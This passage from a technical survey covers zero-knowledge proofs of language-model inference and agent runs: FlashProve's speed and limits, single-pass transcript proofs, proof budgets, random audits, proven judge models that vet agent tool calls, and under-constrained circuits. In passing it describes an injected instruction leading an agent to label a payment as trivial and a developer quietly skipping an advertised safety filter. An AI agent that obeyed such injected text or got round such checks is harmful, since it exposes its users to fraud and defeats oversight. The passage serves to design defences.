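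The startup Attestable has reported a much higher speed for an alpha version. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* gives the speed as 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B, with 16K tokens on one H100 GPU, which would take about five minutes for the whole text. As of August 2026, outsiders had no public way to repeat the test. The claim is plausible, since Sable has since reached 41 tokens a second with a model and text of similar size, but Attestable's figure is self-reported and the product is unreleased.

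### FlashProve

Anthropic released FlashProve on 2 November 2026 and made the code open source. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) lists contributors from Anthropic, the Swiss university EPFL, MIT and the proof company StarkWare. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Anthropic calling the work "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda".

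The test model was Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. It is a mixture of experts, meaning it sends each token through only some of its parts, so each token uses about 17 billion parameters. The team took a public version with 4-bit weights and converted it to integers.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and that one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. Solberg gives the limit as 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch. A provider that proved requests one at a time would have to commit again after 688,127 requests.

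Batching also greatly affects speed. The table combines figures from Razzaq (2026), *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, and 孙 (2026), *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, a Chinese account of the technical report. All figures are for one H100 with 24 processor cores, and each request is a window of 1,024 tokens.

| Requests in the batch | Time for the batch | GPU time per request | Tokens per second |
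|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 s | 58 s | about 17.5 |
| 24 | 223 s | 9.3 s | 110 |
| 64 | about 530 s | 8.3 s | 123 |

The developers describe the batch of 64 as unreliable on GPUs with 80 GB of memory, so 24 is the practical choice.

Each proof is 18.78 MB, and the customer also downloads about 6.5 MB once per commitment. Checking a proof takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one, so it makes sense to check many proofs in parallel, one per thread. Running the model on a rack of H100s takes much less time than checking the proof, but the customer can do the check without the GPUs or the weights.

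The overhead that Song cites comes from a comparison with vLLM, a common program for serving models, on eight H100s. According to 孙, proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as processing the prompts, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. Generating a reply takes additional GPU time, so the overhead relative to a complete request should be lower.

Before FlashProve, only VerInf had produced proofs for Maverick. 孙 reports that VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens, and that the proof was 93.6 GB and took 17.7 hours to check. VerInf ran on a DGX Spark, a desktop machine with far less computing power than an H100, so part of FlashProve's lead comes from the hardware.

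### How many output tokens one proof covers

孙 and Solberg agree that a FlashProve proof checks one output token by default. The proof shows that the committed model gave its highest score to the first token after the prompt. The rate of 110 tokens a second includes every token in the window, and nearly all of them belong to the prompt. A batch of 24 proofs checks 24 output tokens in 223 seconds, or about one every nine seconds.

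A proof that covers only the first token is weak evidence that the stated model wrote the whole reply. If the reply begins with "The" or "Yes", a cheaper model would often have begun it the same way. A provider could send the cheaper model's answer, run the stated model afterwards to make the proof, and pass the check whenever the first tokens matched.

FlashProve has an option that checks every token of a stored reply. Using it added no measurable time, because the prover already runs the whole window through the model. In that test, the system checked 39.1 reply tokens a second, which suggests replies of around 360 tokens if the batches were the same size. But Solberg notes that this option uses a looser rule than "the highest-scoring token". A customer who wants evidence about a full answer should ask for this option and find out exactly how much the rule allows.

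### What makes FlashProve fast, and what limits it

The work of proving grows with the 17 billion parameters that a token uses, not with all 400 billion. In each of Maverick's mixture-of-experts layers, a small network called a router sends the token to one of 128 experts, and another expert processes every token. The proof covers only the experts that ran, but it checks that the router's choice was correct. Otherwise, a provider could send every token to whichever expert it preferred. The proof doesn't reveal which expert ran, although the model's overall architecture is public.

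FlashProve keeps about 232 GB of weights in ordinary memory and moves them to the GPU a segment at a time, so one 80 GB GPU is enough if the machine has around 290 GB of ordinary memory. Requests in a batch share the part of the proof that ties the calculation to the weight commitment. The cryptography is hash-based, as in STARKs.

The provider proves replies in batches, so it has to send them before it can prove them. A customer gets the answer at once and the proof minutes later, and by then an agent may have acted on a tampered reply. FlashProve therefore can't be used to verify each reply before an agent acts on it, but it could still be used to audit replies afterward.

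The 1,024-token limit is a bigger problem for agents. A 2,000-byte tool description is about 500 tokens, so two would nearly fill the window before the user's request is added.

### What the Lean proofs cover

Claude, Anthropic's model, helped build FlashProve. Constantin reports that the team turned to machine-checked proofs because Claude's choices can be hard to audit. They wrote the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each logical step. The proofs establish that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge.

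The release includes two verifiers. One is slow, written in Lean, and proven to accept only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The other is a fast C++ program for everyday use. Pogorelec reports that the two agreed on every test proof, which is good evidence, but not a guarantee, that they will agree on untested proofs. A customer with a lot at stake could run both.

The team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code describe the same system. A person still has to read the Lean statements and confirm that they express the intended claims.

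No part of the prover has been formally verified. This matters less for soundness than for secrecy. A correct verifier rejects a false proof no matter how the prover made it, so the customer can rely on the verifier. But the prover adds the randomness that hides the weights, and if a bug made that randomness predictable, the proofs could leak the weights and still pass every check. The provider therefore has to audit the prover.

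### Why published speeds rarely compare

The time per parameter per token allows a rough comparison. Solberg calculated the figures for zkLLM, FlashProve and Sable, and the other three follow from the published times. They count only the parameters that a token uses. The Attestable figure assumes that Gemma 4 31B uses all its parameters for every token.

| System | Model | Tokens | Hardware | Time to prove | Trillionths of a second per parameter and token |
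|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 64 | 192-core processor | 147.7 s | about 18,600 |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick | 1,000 | DGX Spark | 14.3 hours | about 3,200 |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-13B | 2,048 | A100 | 803 s | 30.2 |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | 16K | H100 | about 5 minutes | about 0.6 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 24 × 1,024 | H100 | 223 s | 0.56 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 0.69 |
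| Sable | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 84.7 s | 6.27 |

Newer GPUs account for only part of the progress since 2024. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a research meeting, also says the gap between proving and running a model has been closing over the past two years, and calls real-time proofs for frontier models increasingly plausible.

The last two rows show that the measure is a poor guide to individual cases. With the same GPU and text length, Sable takes nine times as long per parameter for one model as for the other. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters for each token, but the computation needed for attention and for committing to all the weights doesn't shrink in proportion.

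The systems in the table also offer different guarantees. FlashProve and zkLLM hide the weights, but Sable doesn't. Each Sable proof opens part of the encoded weights, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct all of them. Sable is therefore suitable only for open models. Its proofs are also larger, at 134.8 MiB for 4,096 tokens. But a Sable proof covers every token of the reply and allows contexts sixteen times as long as FlashProve's.

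Overhead ratios are even less reliable, because they depend on the baseline the developers choose. Solberg reports that a 4,096-token proof takes 50 times as long as running the model on Sable's own integer engine. The same proof takes about 90 times as long as running an ordinary 8-bit version of the model on SGLang, a popular serving program. A buyer should ignore the ratios and ask for the time, memory and proof size for their own model and typical prompt, on hardware they can rent.

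### Sampling and early stopping

Most chat services choose each token at random, giving higher-scoring tokens a better chance, instead of always picking the highest-scoring one. A provider that controls the randomness can steer the answer, just as an operator who chose the seed could steer the supplier inspection.

Unlike FlashProve, Sable checks sampling. It computes the random numbers from a hash of the customer's one-time number, the commitment to the model's weights, the prompt and the sampling settings. Suppose the model is choosing between three suppliers with probability weights of 4,096, 2,048 and 1,024, and the hash produces the fraction 0.7. Multiplying 0.7 by the total, 7,168, and rounding down gives 5,017. This falls in the second supplier's range, from 4,096 to 6,144, so the second supplier is the only valid answer. Solberg found that this check added 304 lookups to a proof that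 already had 108 billion.

The provider could still refuse to answer until a customer's number led to the supplier the provider wanted. A customer can detect this by counting refusals.

A provider might also cut a reply short to save money. In FlashProve, a truncated reply passes as a complete one. An agent that asked for the risks in a contract might then receive only the first three of eight, with a valid proof. Sable's statement requires a reply to end with the model's own end marker or at the agreed maximum length.

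### Batching and floating-point arithmetic

Integer arithmetic removes the rounding differences that batching causes in ordinary models, as long as the provider serves the integer model to customers.

A Sable proof of several texts exposes some intermediate values from all of them, so a provider can't batch different customers' requests without risking their privacy. FlashProve's proofs hide these values, which makes such batching safe.

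If a provider serves an ordinary floating-point model and proves an integer copy, the two will sometimes disagree. The best published comparisons measure how often the copy picks a different top token from the 16-bit original on ordinary text:

| Version of the model | Top token differs from the original |
|---|---|
| Ordinary 8-bit floating-point version of Qwen2.5-32B | 4.5% |
| FlashProve's integer Maverick, two sets of text | 6.8% and 9.4% |
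| Sable's integer Qwen2.5-32B | 13.7% |

Even if only 6.8% of tokens differed, a 100-token reply would match at every position less than once in a thousand tries, assuming the differences were independent. Full matches are probably more common in practice, since models assign higher probabilities to their own replies than to text written by people. Still, the low chance of a full match helps explain why FlashProve checks whole replies with a looser rule.

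Song regards this mismatch as the central flaw of the integer approach. An honest provider may be unable to prove that it generated a reply. Whether a proof succeeds depends on the model's hidden calculations, so each failure reveals a little about them, even if the proofs themselves reveal nothing.

Serving the integer model avoids the mismatch but somewhat reduces quality. Solberg found that Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 81.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, compared with 83.2% for the original. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 88.0%, compared with 88.6%. More precise attention would recover about a third of the lost prediction quality, but Solberg estimates that it would lengthen proofs by 30% at 4,096 tokens and 68% at 16,384. Speed is less of an obstacle, because with 32 requests at once the integer engine generated tokens at 79% of the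 rate of the ordinary 8-bit version, although it took 2.7 times as long to process the prompts.

Song proposes to keep the floating-point model unchanged and prove a weaker claim. In FlashProve-Next, the server runs the model as usual and records values along the way. The prover commits to this record, and a hash then selects random blocks of the calculation to check. Each block must match a reference result to within the rounding error that the hardware could have produced. Because each check starts from the server's recorded inputs, small errors don't build up from layer to layer.

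The default settings detect a provider that gets at least half of the calculation wrong, measured by computing work. Each of 105 random checks then has at least an even chance of finding a bad block, so the probability that all of them miss is at most $2^{-105}$. A provider could keep generating new records until the hash selected only good blocks, but $2^{64}$ attempts would succeed with a probability of only about $2^{-41}$. Three separate pools need 105 checks each, or 315 in total.

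A provider that cheats on slightly less than half of the work can pass every time. Song argues that this matters little in practice, because the usual ways to save money, such as sending a request to a smaller model, make nearly all the work wrong. Lowering this threshold from half to a tenth would take 2,073 checks and about 6.6 times as much proving.

The approach is promising because providers could keep their existing servers, but it is at an earlier stage than FlashProve. A proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, took 450 seconds of GPU time with a weaker security setting than the 315 checks provide. Song also hasn't completed the proof that this faster version hides the weights. For now, a provider with a closed model has to choose between FlashProve's exact claim about an integer copy of the model and hardware attestation of the model it actually serves.

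## Proving a whole agent run within a budget

The systems built for language models prove one reply at a time, but an agent run contains dozens of replies with tool results between them. Proving a whole run requires a proof for each piece and a way to link those proofs. Suppose one proof shows that the price filter returned $799, and another shows that the stated model decided to buy after reading a price. If nothing connects the two proofs, the provider could have given the model a price of $599. The full set of linked proofs also has to fit within the budget.

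### Linking each output to the next input

A shared commitment usually links the two proofs. The provider commits once to the filter's reply. One proof shows that the filter's output matches this commitment, and the other shows that the model's input does too. Because the commitment is binding, both proofs must be about the same text. A customer who is allowed to see the reply can compare the two texts directly.

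In zkComposer, Sanjaya and colleagues link groups of layers inside one model this way. The two proofs share one commitment. If each proof made its own, it would add fresh random masks, so the same values would produce two different commitments and the prover would need another proof to show that they match. Each use of the shared commitment reveals one masked value, so the mask must contain enough randomness to cover every use. In a simple chain of layers, the commitment is used twice, and the prover can work out the number of uses in advance from the model's architecture.

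An agent run is harder to plan. A tool result from step 1 stays in the model's context, so if every call in a 40-step run has its own proof, 39 later proofs may use the commitment to that result. The number of steps isn't known at the start, so the prover would have to set a maximum.

Once the commitments exist, the prover can make all the proofs in parallel. zkComposer was 4.83 times as fast as zkGPT on 192 cores and 2.87 times as fast on 16. The gain depends on splitting the work evenly, because the customer has to wait for the slowest proof. Agent steps rarely take equal amounts of work, and one step that reads a long file could delay the whole result.

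zkComposer can also split the text. For each token it reads, a model computes intermediate results called keys and values, which it uses again for every later token. The prover commits to the keys and values of one block of text, and the proof for the next block takes them as input. With an agent, a provider could use this to prove only the tokens that each step adds, and could start while the agent is still working. Sanjaya and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-2, not on an agent.

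### Compressing the chain with recursion

Linking leaves the customer with a pile of proofs to check. Recursion reduces the pile to one by putting the verifier of one proof inside the circuit of the next. Let $c_0$ be a commitment to the agent's starting context, and $c_1$, $c_2$ and so on commitments to the context after each step:

1. The first proof shows that step 1 correctly turned $c_0$ into $c_1$.
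2. The second proof shows that a valid proof exists for the move from $c_0$ to $c_1$, and that step 2 correctly turned $c_1$ into $c_2$.
3. The prover continues in the same way. After forty steps, a single proof covers everything from $c_0$ to $c_{40}$.

A zkVM merges its segment proofs by the same principle. o1Labs proposes applying it to teams of agents, with each sub-agent's proof folded into the proof of the agent that assigned the task. An outsider would then check one receipt for the whole workflow.

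The work needed to fold in an inner proof depends on how hard that proof is to check. Checking a FlashProve proof takes 21 seconds on one processor thread, or about 63 billion cycles at 3 GHz. A zkVM that proves a million cycles a second would take around 17 hours to fold it in. Folding in a range proof that takes a millisecond to check would take about three seconds. A purpose-built circuit would be faster for both, but for now recursion suits rule checks much better than proofs of large models.

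A compressed receipt also contains less detail, as o1Labs points out, because its reader learns only that the workflow stayed within its policy. Gopalakrishna describes the same trade-off for range proofs along a chain of agents, where separate proofs delay every handover but record each one in the log. An operator who may later need to find out which agent approved an order should keep the separate entries.

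### One forward pass for a whole transcript

zkAgent, by Wang and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, is the most direct attempt to prove an entire run. It addresses a provider that substitutes a cheaper model or invents tool results to steer what the agent does next. This can happen even when the agent's own software runs on the user's device, because the model and many of the tools run on the provider's servers.

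The obvious method is to make a new proof for every token the model writes, each covering all the text so far. zkAgent avoids this by relying on the causal mask, a rule built into these models that lets each token draw only on earlier ones. In the weather example, the model's calculations for the request to `get_weather` are the same whether the text stops there or continues to the final answer. One forward pass, meaning one run of the model over a fixed text, therefore reproduces the calculations behind every earlier reply. The proof goes as follows:

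1. After the run, the prover puts the whole transcript in order, including the user's question, the model's replies and the tool results.
2. It runs the model once over this text. At each position, the model gives a score to every possible next token.
3. For each token that the model wrote, the proof shows that the scores just before it lead to that token.
4. The model didn't write the tool results, so the scores can't vouch for them. Each result needs its own zkTLS or zkVM proof.
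5. The prover combines everything into one proof.

Step 3 covers the whole path from input text to output text. Earlier systems proved only the layers in the middle of the model. zkAgent also proves the steps that turn each token into numbers, encode its position, and choose the next token. Without a proof of that choice, a provider could run the right model and then report a different token from the one the model chose.

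The single pass works only if the conversion to integers doesn't depend on the text. Suppose the converter sets its units based on the largest value it has to convert. If that value is 3.5, it becomes 112 in units of 1/32, which fits the range up to 127, and the number 2.6 becomes 83/32, or about 2.594. If a later tool result produces a value of 15, the units have to grow to 1/8, and the same 2.6 becomes 21/8, or 2.625. The later text has changed an earlier calculation, so the single pass might produce a different token from the one the agent acted on. zkAgent avoids this by setting its units from the model's weights alone. Wang and colleagues describe the scheme as unconditionally complete, meaning an honest provider can make a valid proof for any text.

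On GPT-2 with a transcript of 512 tokens, zkAgent took 0.40 seconds per token to prove, or about 205 seconds in total, and 0.42 seconds to check. The reported speedups over zkGPT are 767 times for proving and 10,384 times for checking. The comparison uses a checking time of 4,361 seconds for zkGPT, about 8.5 seconds for each of 512 tokens, so it apparently compares one zkAgent proof with 512 zkGPT proofs. Most of the gain would then come from proving the text once instead of 512 times, which is a real saving for agents but doesn't make the cryptography itself hundreds of times faster.

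In a second test, a real run of a coding assistant took 99.74 seconds to prove and 0.28 seconds to check. The abstract doesn't give the assistant's model, the hardware or the length of the transcript. At the GPT-2 rate, 99.74 seconds would cover only about 250 tokens. Wang and colleagues conclude that zkAgent makes verifiable agent execution practical, but readers can't base a budget on this result without knowing the model and the transcript length.

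The GPT-2 figure allows a rough comparison with FlashProve. GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, so 0.40 seconds per token is about 3,200 trillionths of a second per parameter per token, while FlashProve takes 0.56 trillionths. At zkAgent's rate, proving a model that uses 17 billion parameters per token would take 55 seconds per token, or almost 13 days for a transcript of 20,000 tokens. Small models and different hardware distort such comparisons, but they can't explain all of a gap this large. A provider would therefore want to combine zkAgent's single pass with a faster proof system.

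### A budget for forty steps

Consider an agent that takes forty steps, each of which adds 500 tokens of model output and tool results. The finished transcript has 20,000 tokens. If the provider proves every call separately, the first proof covers 500 tokens, the second 1,000 and the last 20,000. The total is

$$500 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 40) = 500 \times 820 = 410{,}000 \text{ tokens},$$

which is 20.5 times the length of the transcript. In general, $n$ equal steps cost $(n+1)/2$ times as much to prove separately as in one pass, so the difference grows with the length of the run.

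FlashProve proves 110 tokens a second on one H100, which gives a rough idea of how long proving takes. The prices in the table assume that an H100 rents for $3 an hour, and they scale in proportion to that rate.

| Steps | Transcript | One pass | Every call separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,000 tokens | 45 s, $0.04 | 4.2 min, $0.21 |
| 40 | 20,000 tokens | 3.0 min, $0.15 | 62 min, $3.11 |
| 200 | 100,000 tokens | 15 min, $0.76 | 25 hours, $76 |

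Text that is present from the start adds more time to the separate proofs than to the single pass, because each separate proof covers it again. Ten tool descriptions of 500 tokens each would add 5,000 tokens to the forty-step transcript. The single pass would then take 3.8 minutes, and the separate proofs would take 92 minutes. A run therefore takes less time to prove if the agent loads only the tools it needs.

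This budget is hypothetical. FlashProve can handle only 1,024 tokens at a time, a limit the agent would reach after two steps. By default, each proof covers only one output token. Nobody has published a proof of a 20,000-token agent run with a model of this size.

The speed of 110 tokens a second also depends on the provider proving 24 requests together. A single request is proved at about 17.5 tokens a second. At that speed, proving the forty-step run would take 19 minutes in one pass and 6.5 hours with separate proofs.

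Attention raises the figures further, because the work it requires grows with the square of the length. In Sable, attention makes up about half of the work at 16,384 tokens. If the same proportion held here, the single pass would take about 6 minutes instead of 3, and the separate proofs about 107 minutes instead of 62. As a check on this estimate, Sable has proved texts of about 16,000 tokens at 41 tokens a second with a 32-billion-parameter model, or in under 7 minutes each. So a few minutes of GPU time is a realistic target for a run of this length, at least for an open model. However, Sable's statement covers one prompt and one reply, and would have to be extended to a transcript with many replies.

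Whether this is expensive depends on the number of runs and what each is worth. A company with a thousand forty-step runs a day would need about two H100s running continuously if it proved each run in a single pass at FlashProve's speed, or about 43 if it proved each step separately. Even 15 cents may be more than a run is worth if the agent only looks up the weather, but it is negligible for an agent that buys machinery.

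### Storing and checking the proofs

Each FlashProve proof is 18.78 MB. Five forty-step runs with a proof for every call produce 200 proofs, or about 3.8 GB. A thousand forty-step runs a day would produce about 750 GB of proofs daily. By contrast, 200 proofs of a spending cap, at 672 bytes each, take up 134 KB. A full twelve-layer proof in *NanoZK* is about 83 KB, so 200 would take up less than 17 MB, but the model is much smaller.

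A customer could check the 200 FlashProve proofs in 70 minutes on one processor thread, or in a little over three minutes on 24 threads if the simultaneous checks don't slow each other down. The customer can then delete the proofs and keep a signed note of the result, unless an outsider may later want to repeat the check. A payment dispute can start months after the run, so proofs that may be needed for one should be kept for as long as disputes are allowed.

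### Proving before or after the agent acts

If the agent waits for each proof, it never acts on a reply that fails the check, but the run takes longer. A FlashProve proof of a single request takes 58 seconds, so forty in a row would add almost 39 minutes, even if every context fitted into the window. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of trust between agents and blockchains, says interactive agents need replies in less than a second. Waiting for each proof also makes the prover a single point of failure, because the agent has to stop if the prover does.

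Proving afterwards lets the provider batch requests, which cuts GPU time per request from 58 seconds to 9.3. The provider can also use spare capacity at night. But a late proof can't undo what the agent has already done. If a tampered reply led the agent to pay a thief, a failed proof shows who was at fault but does not return the money. Late proofs therefore work best with a contract that makes the provider pay for damage.

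During the run, the provider has to prepare for late proofs. At each step it should send the customer a signed commitment to the model, the context and the reply. Otherwise it could rewrite the transcript before proving it. It must also keep the transcripts and the exact version of the weights, since it can't prove a reply from a model it has deleted.

A sensible compromise is to let the agent do reversible work without waiting and delay only the irreversible step. An agent could compare suppliers and fill in an order over 39 steps, then wait for the proof of the transcript before paying. At the speeds above, the wait would be three to six minutes. Proving blocks of text during the run, as zkComposer's design allows, could shorten it.

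### Proving only the calls that matter

Proving only the few steps in a run that can do serious harm saves less than one might expect, because the proof of a call has to cover the whole context that the model read. A payment at step 40 requires a proof over 20,000 tokens, the same as the whole run. Proving three payments separately, at steps 10, 25 and 40, would mean covering 5,000 + 12,500 + 20,000 = 37,500 tokens, almost twice as many as one pass over the whole run.

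The savings come from choosing which runs to prove. If only one run in fifty ends in a payment, the provider can skip the other 49. It can also stop the pass at the last important call. The rule for choosing should be fixed in advance and easy to check, for example "every run that calls a tool with permission to spend". If the agent chose which calls were important, an injected instruction could make it label a payment as trivial.

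A proof of the model alone would leave out the tool results that the payment depended on. In the laptop example, the price list needs a zkTLS or zkVM proof, but the results of unrelated searches earlier in the run do not. Each tool proof takes seconds, so proving only the results that the payment depended on also saves time.

A provider can also prove only selected parts of the model's calculation. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI systems while they run, cites DSperse, a system by Ivanov and colleagues, as evidence that this reduces the computing resources needed. The other parts remain unchecked, like the layers that *NanoZK* skips.

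### Proving a small judge instead of the agent

If the customer mainly wants to prevent forbidden actions, it may not matter which model proposed them. o1Labs therefore recommends proving only the checkpoint that approves or refuses each action. The proof takes milliseconds for a numerical rule. If a rule requires judgement, such as deciding whether an email fits the user's task, the checkpoint can be a small model.

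Katkar, Karkele and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind in *NiyamAI*. At the start of a session, the system records the permitted tools and their limits in an "intent contract" and commits to it with SHA-256. The system intercepts each of the agent's tool calls and passes it to a judge model isolated from the agent. If the judge approves, the system uses the ezkl toolkit to prove that the judge ran correctly. The tool runs only after the proof passes. Outsiders can check the proof without seeing the judge's weights, but the proof system relies on a trusted setup.

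A proof added 2.26 seconds to each approved action on average, and checking it took 53 milliseconds. Together, these add about 93 seconds over forty actions. This delay is tolerable for an agent that works in the background, and checking the proof can stop a bad call, unlike an audit done afterward.

Katkar and colleagues tested the judge on 2,000 scenarios from Agent-SafetyBench, a public collection of risky situations for agents. It reached an F1 score of 88.5% and wrongly blocked 1.1% of safe actions. These two figures imply that it missed roughly one unsafe scenario in five. Where only one of two systems gave the right answer, NiyamAI beat Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails by 390 scenarios to 20, Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 by 115 to 13 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard by 384 to 19. But Katkar and colleagues acknowledge that they had adapted their judge to this benchmark, while the other three systems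 had not been adapted, so the comparison is weak evidence of which judge would do best on a company's own tasks.

When the judge misses an unsafe action, the proof is still valid, because it shows only that the judge approved. The contract matters for the same reason. *[Draft/Idea] Confidential Agent Policy Verdicts*, a proposal on an Ethereum forum, warns that a set of rules that permits everything also produces valid proofs. So the customer should see the contract or have someone they trust approve it.

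Hardware attestation can do the same job more quickly. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) considers a developer who advertises a public safety filter but skips or weakens it. To rule this out, the developer runs the filter and the agent in a protected area of the processor, and users check the attestation against the filter's published code. Sahara AI, which produced the paper, tested this on Amazon's Nitro enclaves with one filter for harmful content and another for false statements. The check caught every simulated attack, including changes to the filter's code and to the agent's response. Responses took about 34% longer on average, and producing an attestation took about 100 milliseconds, compared with 2.26 seconds for a NiyamAI proof. The attested filter looks like the better choice for most operators. A proof is worth the extra two seconds when the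 customer doesn't trust the chip's manufacturer or when the filter has to stay secret.

Zhou proposes proving that a replayed output matches the original, which also avoids proving the model. Zhou estimates that the comparison needs about ten thousand equations, while a circuit for the model itself needs around ten billion. Zhou ties each proof to one auditor's public key so that a compromised agent can't take it to a more lenient auditor. This also prevents the auditor from passing the proof on as evidence, so the proof is a poor fit for a receipt that many parties should be able to check.

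### Auditing at random

A provider can also prove a small random sample. The customer and the provider would proceed like this:

1. During the run, the provider sends a signed commitment for each call.
2. Afterwards, the customer picks calls at random.
3. The provider has to prove each of those calls against its commitment by a deadline.
4. The customer treats a missing proof as a failed one.

The order is essential because a provider that knew in advance which calls the customer would pick could use the right model for those alone. If a provider could decline an audit without penalty, it would decline whenever it had cheated.

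If the customer audits a random fraction $q$ of calls and the provider has altered $k$ of them, the chance of catching at least one altered call is $1 - (1-q)^k$. With $q$ = 5%, that chance is about 95% if the provider altered 60 calls and 5% if it altered one. Random audits are therefore likely to catch a provider that routinely substitutes a cheaper model, but they would usually miss a single changed payment.

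If a provider has a 5% chance of being caught cheating, the penalty must be more than 20 times its gain to deter it. A provider that saves one cent by using a cheaper model would need to lose more than 20 cents. Someone who gains $10,000 by altering one bank transfer would need to lose more than $200,000, and might disappear before paying.

An audit of single calls has a hidden cost, because each proof covers the full context. In the forty-step run the average context is 10,250 tokens, so auditing two calls covers 20,500 tokens, slightly more than one pass over the whole run. Where a single pass is possible, the customer should pick whole runs instead:

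| What the provider proves | Average per run | One altered call | 60 altered calls in 60 runs | 60 altered calls in two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every run, in one pass | 3.0 min | caught | caught | caught |
| 5% of calls, separately | 3.1 min | 5% | 95% | 95% |
| 5% of runs, in one pass | 9 s | 5% | 95% | 10% |

When a customer samples whole runs, a provider that cheats throughout two runs escapes detection unless the customer picks one of them, as the last column shows. The customer can reduce this risk by auditing expensive runs more often. For example, a company could require proofs for every run that spends more than $1,000 and for 5% of the rest, to protect itself against both a single large theft and routine substitution.

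### Sub-agents, summaries and closed models

Long runs seldom have one growing context, because many agents hand parts of a task to sub-agents or replace old messages with a summary when the context gets too long. Both practices shorten the texts the provider has to prove. The table compares the forty-step run with two variants. In one, the model writes a 1,000-token summary after step 20 and continues from that summary alone. In the other, four sub-agents take ten steps each, and a coordinating agent takes four further steps of 500 tokens each to assign the work and read the results.

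| Arrangement | One pass per context | Every call separately |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, full context | 20,000 tokens, 3.0 min | 410,000 tokens, 62 min |
| One agent, one summary | 22,000 tokens, 3.3 min | 241,000 tokens, 37 min |
| Four sub-agents and a coordinator | 22,000 tokens, 3.3 min | 115,000 tokens, 17 min |

The single pass gets slightly longer because some text now appears in two contexts. Attention takes less computation on shorter contexts, which would probably make up for the extra text. The provider can also prove the contexts on several GPUs at once.

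In return, the provider has to link more pieces. After a summary, the proof of the second context must show that this context starts with exactly the text the model wrote at the end of the first. If another model wrote the summary, that model needs its own commitment and proof. If ordinary software dropped the oldest messages instead, a zkVM can prove that the software followed a stated rule. None of these proofs shows that the summary was accurate. A summary that leaves out "never spend more than $500" can lead the model to make a payment it would not have made with the full transcript, so a checkpoint outside the model's context should enforce the limit.

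When an agent uses sub-agents, the proofs must link the coordinator's instruction to the sub-agent's prompt, and the sub-agent's answer to the text the coordinator reads. A sub-agent without a proof breaks the chain. If the coordinator places an order based on a sub-agent's research, a provider that proves only high-stakes calls must also prove the sub-agent's run. A judge such as NiyamAI's must intercept every sub-agent's tools, and its contract must apply to them too. Sub-agents help with random audits because they divide the work into smaller units that take less computation to prove. But the coordinator must commit to the full list of sub-agents before the customer picks which to audit, or it could leave one out.

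With a closed model, only the provider can make a proof, since nobody else has the weights. FlashProve can keep the weights hidden, but *Beyond Training* found that none of the four vendors it reviewed offered proofs of inference as a product, two months before FlashProve's release. A customer can't force a provider to prove anything after the fact or answer a random audit. Replaying calls doesn't help much either, because they go to the same provider, which could substitute the same cheaper model again.

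The judge still works because it checks the proposed action and doesn't depend on which model produced it. For the rest, the customer has to combine weaker evidence. Grigor and colleagues propose an Agent Identity Document that lists an agent's parts and the kind of proof each part requires. For an agent built on a closed model, the document could specify zkTLS for calls to the model, attestation for the agent's own software and a zkVM proof for a small tool. That combination is practical today, but it doesn't prove which model generated the replies.

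## How a valid proof can still mislead and what to check

Every proof a customer receives for an agent run may verify, and the customer can still believe something false. Each proof shows only that certain equations hold for certain hidden numbers. The equations may not express the intended claim, the agent may have requested the wrong proof, or somebody may know how to forge one.

### Missing constraints

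In the proof that an order is at most $10 million, the equation $b(b-1) = 0$ has to hold for each binary digit $b$ of the difference between the cap and the order. Suppose a developer forgets those equations and keeps only the weighted sum. For a $12.5 million order, the difference is −250,000,000 cents. The prover can put −250,000,000 in the first "digit" and 0 in the other 31. The weighted sum then equals the difference, so the verifier accepts the order.

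Ordinary tests would miss this mistake. The developer's prover always fills in zeros and ones, so every valid order passes, and the prover won't generate a proof for an oversized order. An attacker would write a different prover, so tests need deliberately bad values, like the digit of 2 that Gopalakrishna tried on his gateway.

Cryptographers call such a circuit under-constrained. *SoK: What Don't We Know?* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024) collected 141 vulnerabilities in SNARK systems from audit reports, public disclosures and bug trackers. Of these, 99 were in circuits, and 95 of those left a circuit under-constrained. The table groups the 99 circuit vulnerabilities by cause.

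| Mistake in the circuit | Cases |
|---|---|
| Program logic wrongly translated into equations | 34 |
| No constraints on the inputs | 25 |
| A value filled in but not constrained | 14 |
| A circuit reused where its assumptions don't hold | 9 |
| Numbers that wrap around the prime | 8 |
| Other | 9 |

Of the 141 cases, 124 threatened soundness and only 3 threatened secrecy. The sample includes only reported bugs, so leaks may be more common than these counts suggest. In 2024, Chaliasos and colleagues knew of no public case of a criminal exploiting such a bug, but several systems lost money in 2026.

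### The Zcash bug

The most serious known case, which had no confirmed victims, involved Zcash's Orchard pool, which holds coins whose owners and amounts are hidden. To spend a coin, the owner publishes a serial number computed from secret keys, and the network rejects any number that has already been published. The circuit has to check that the keys belong to the coin. It multiplies a fixed point from the coin's address by a secret key and checks that the result matches another point in the address.

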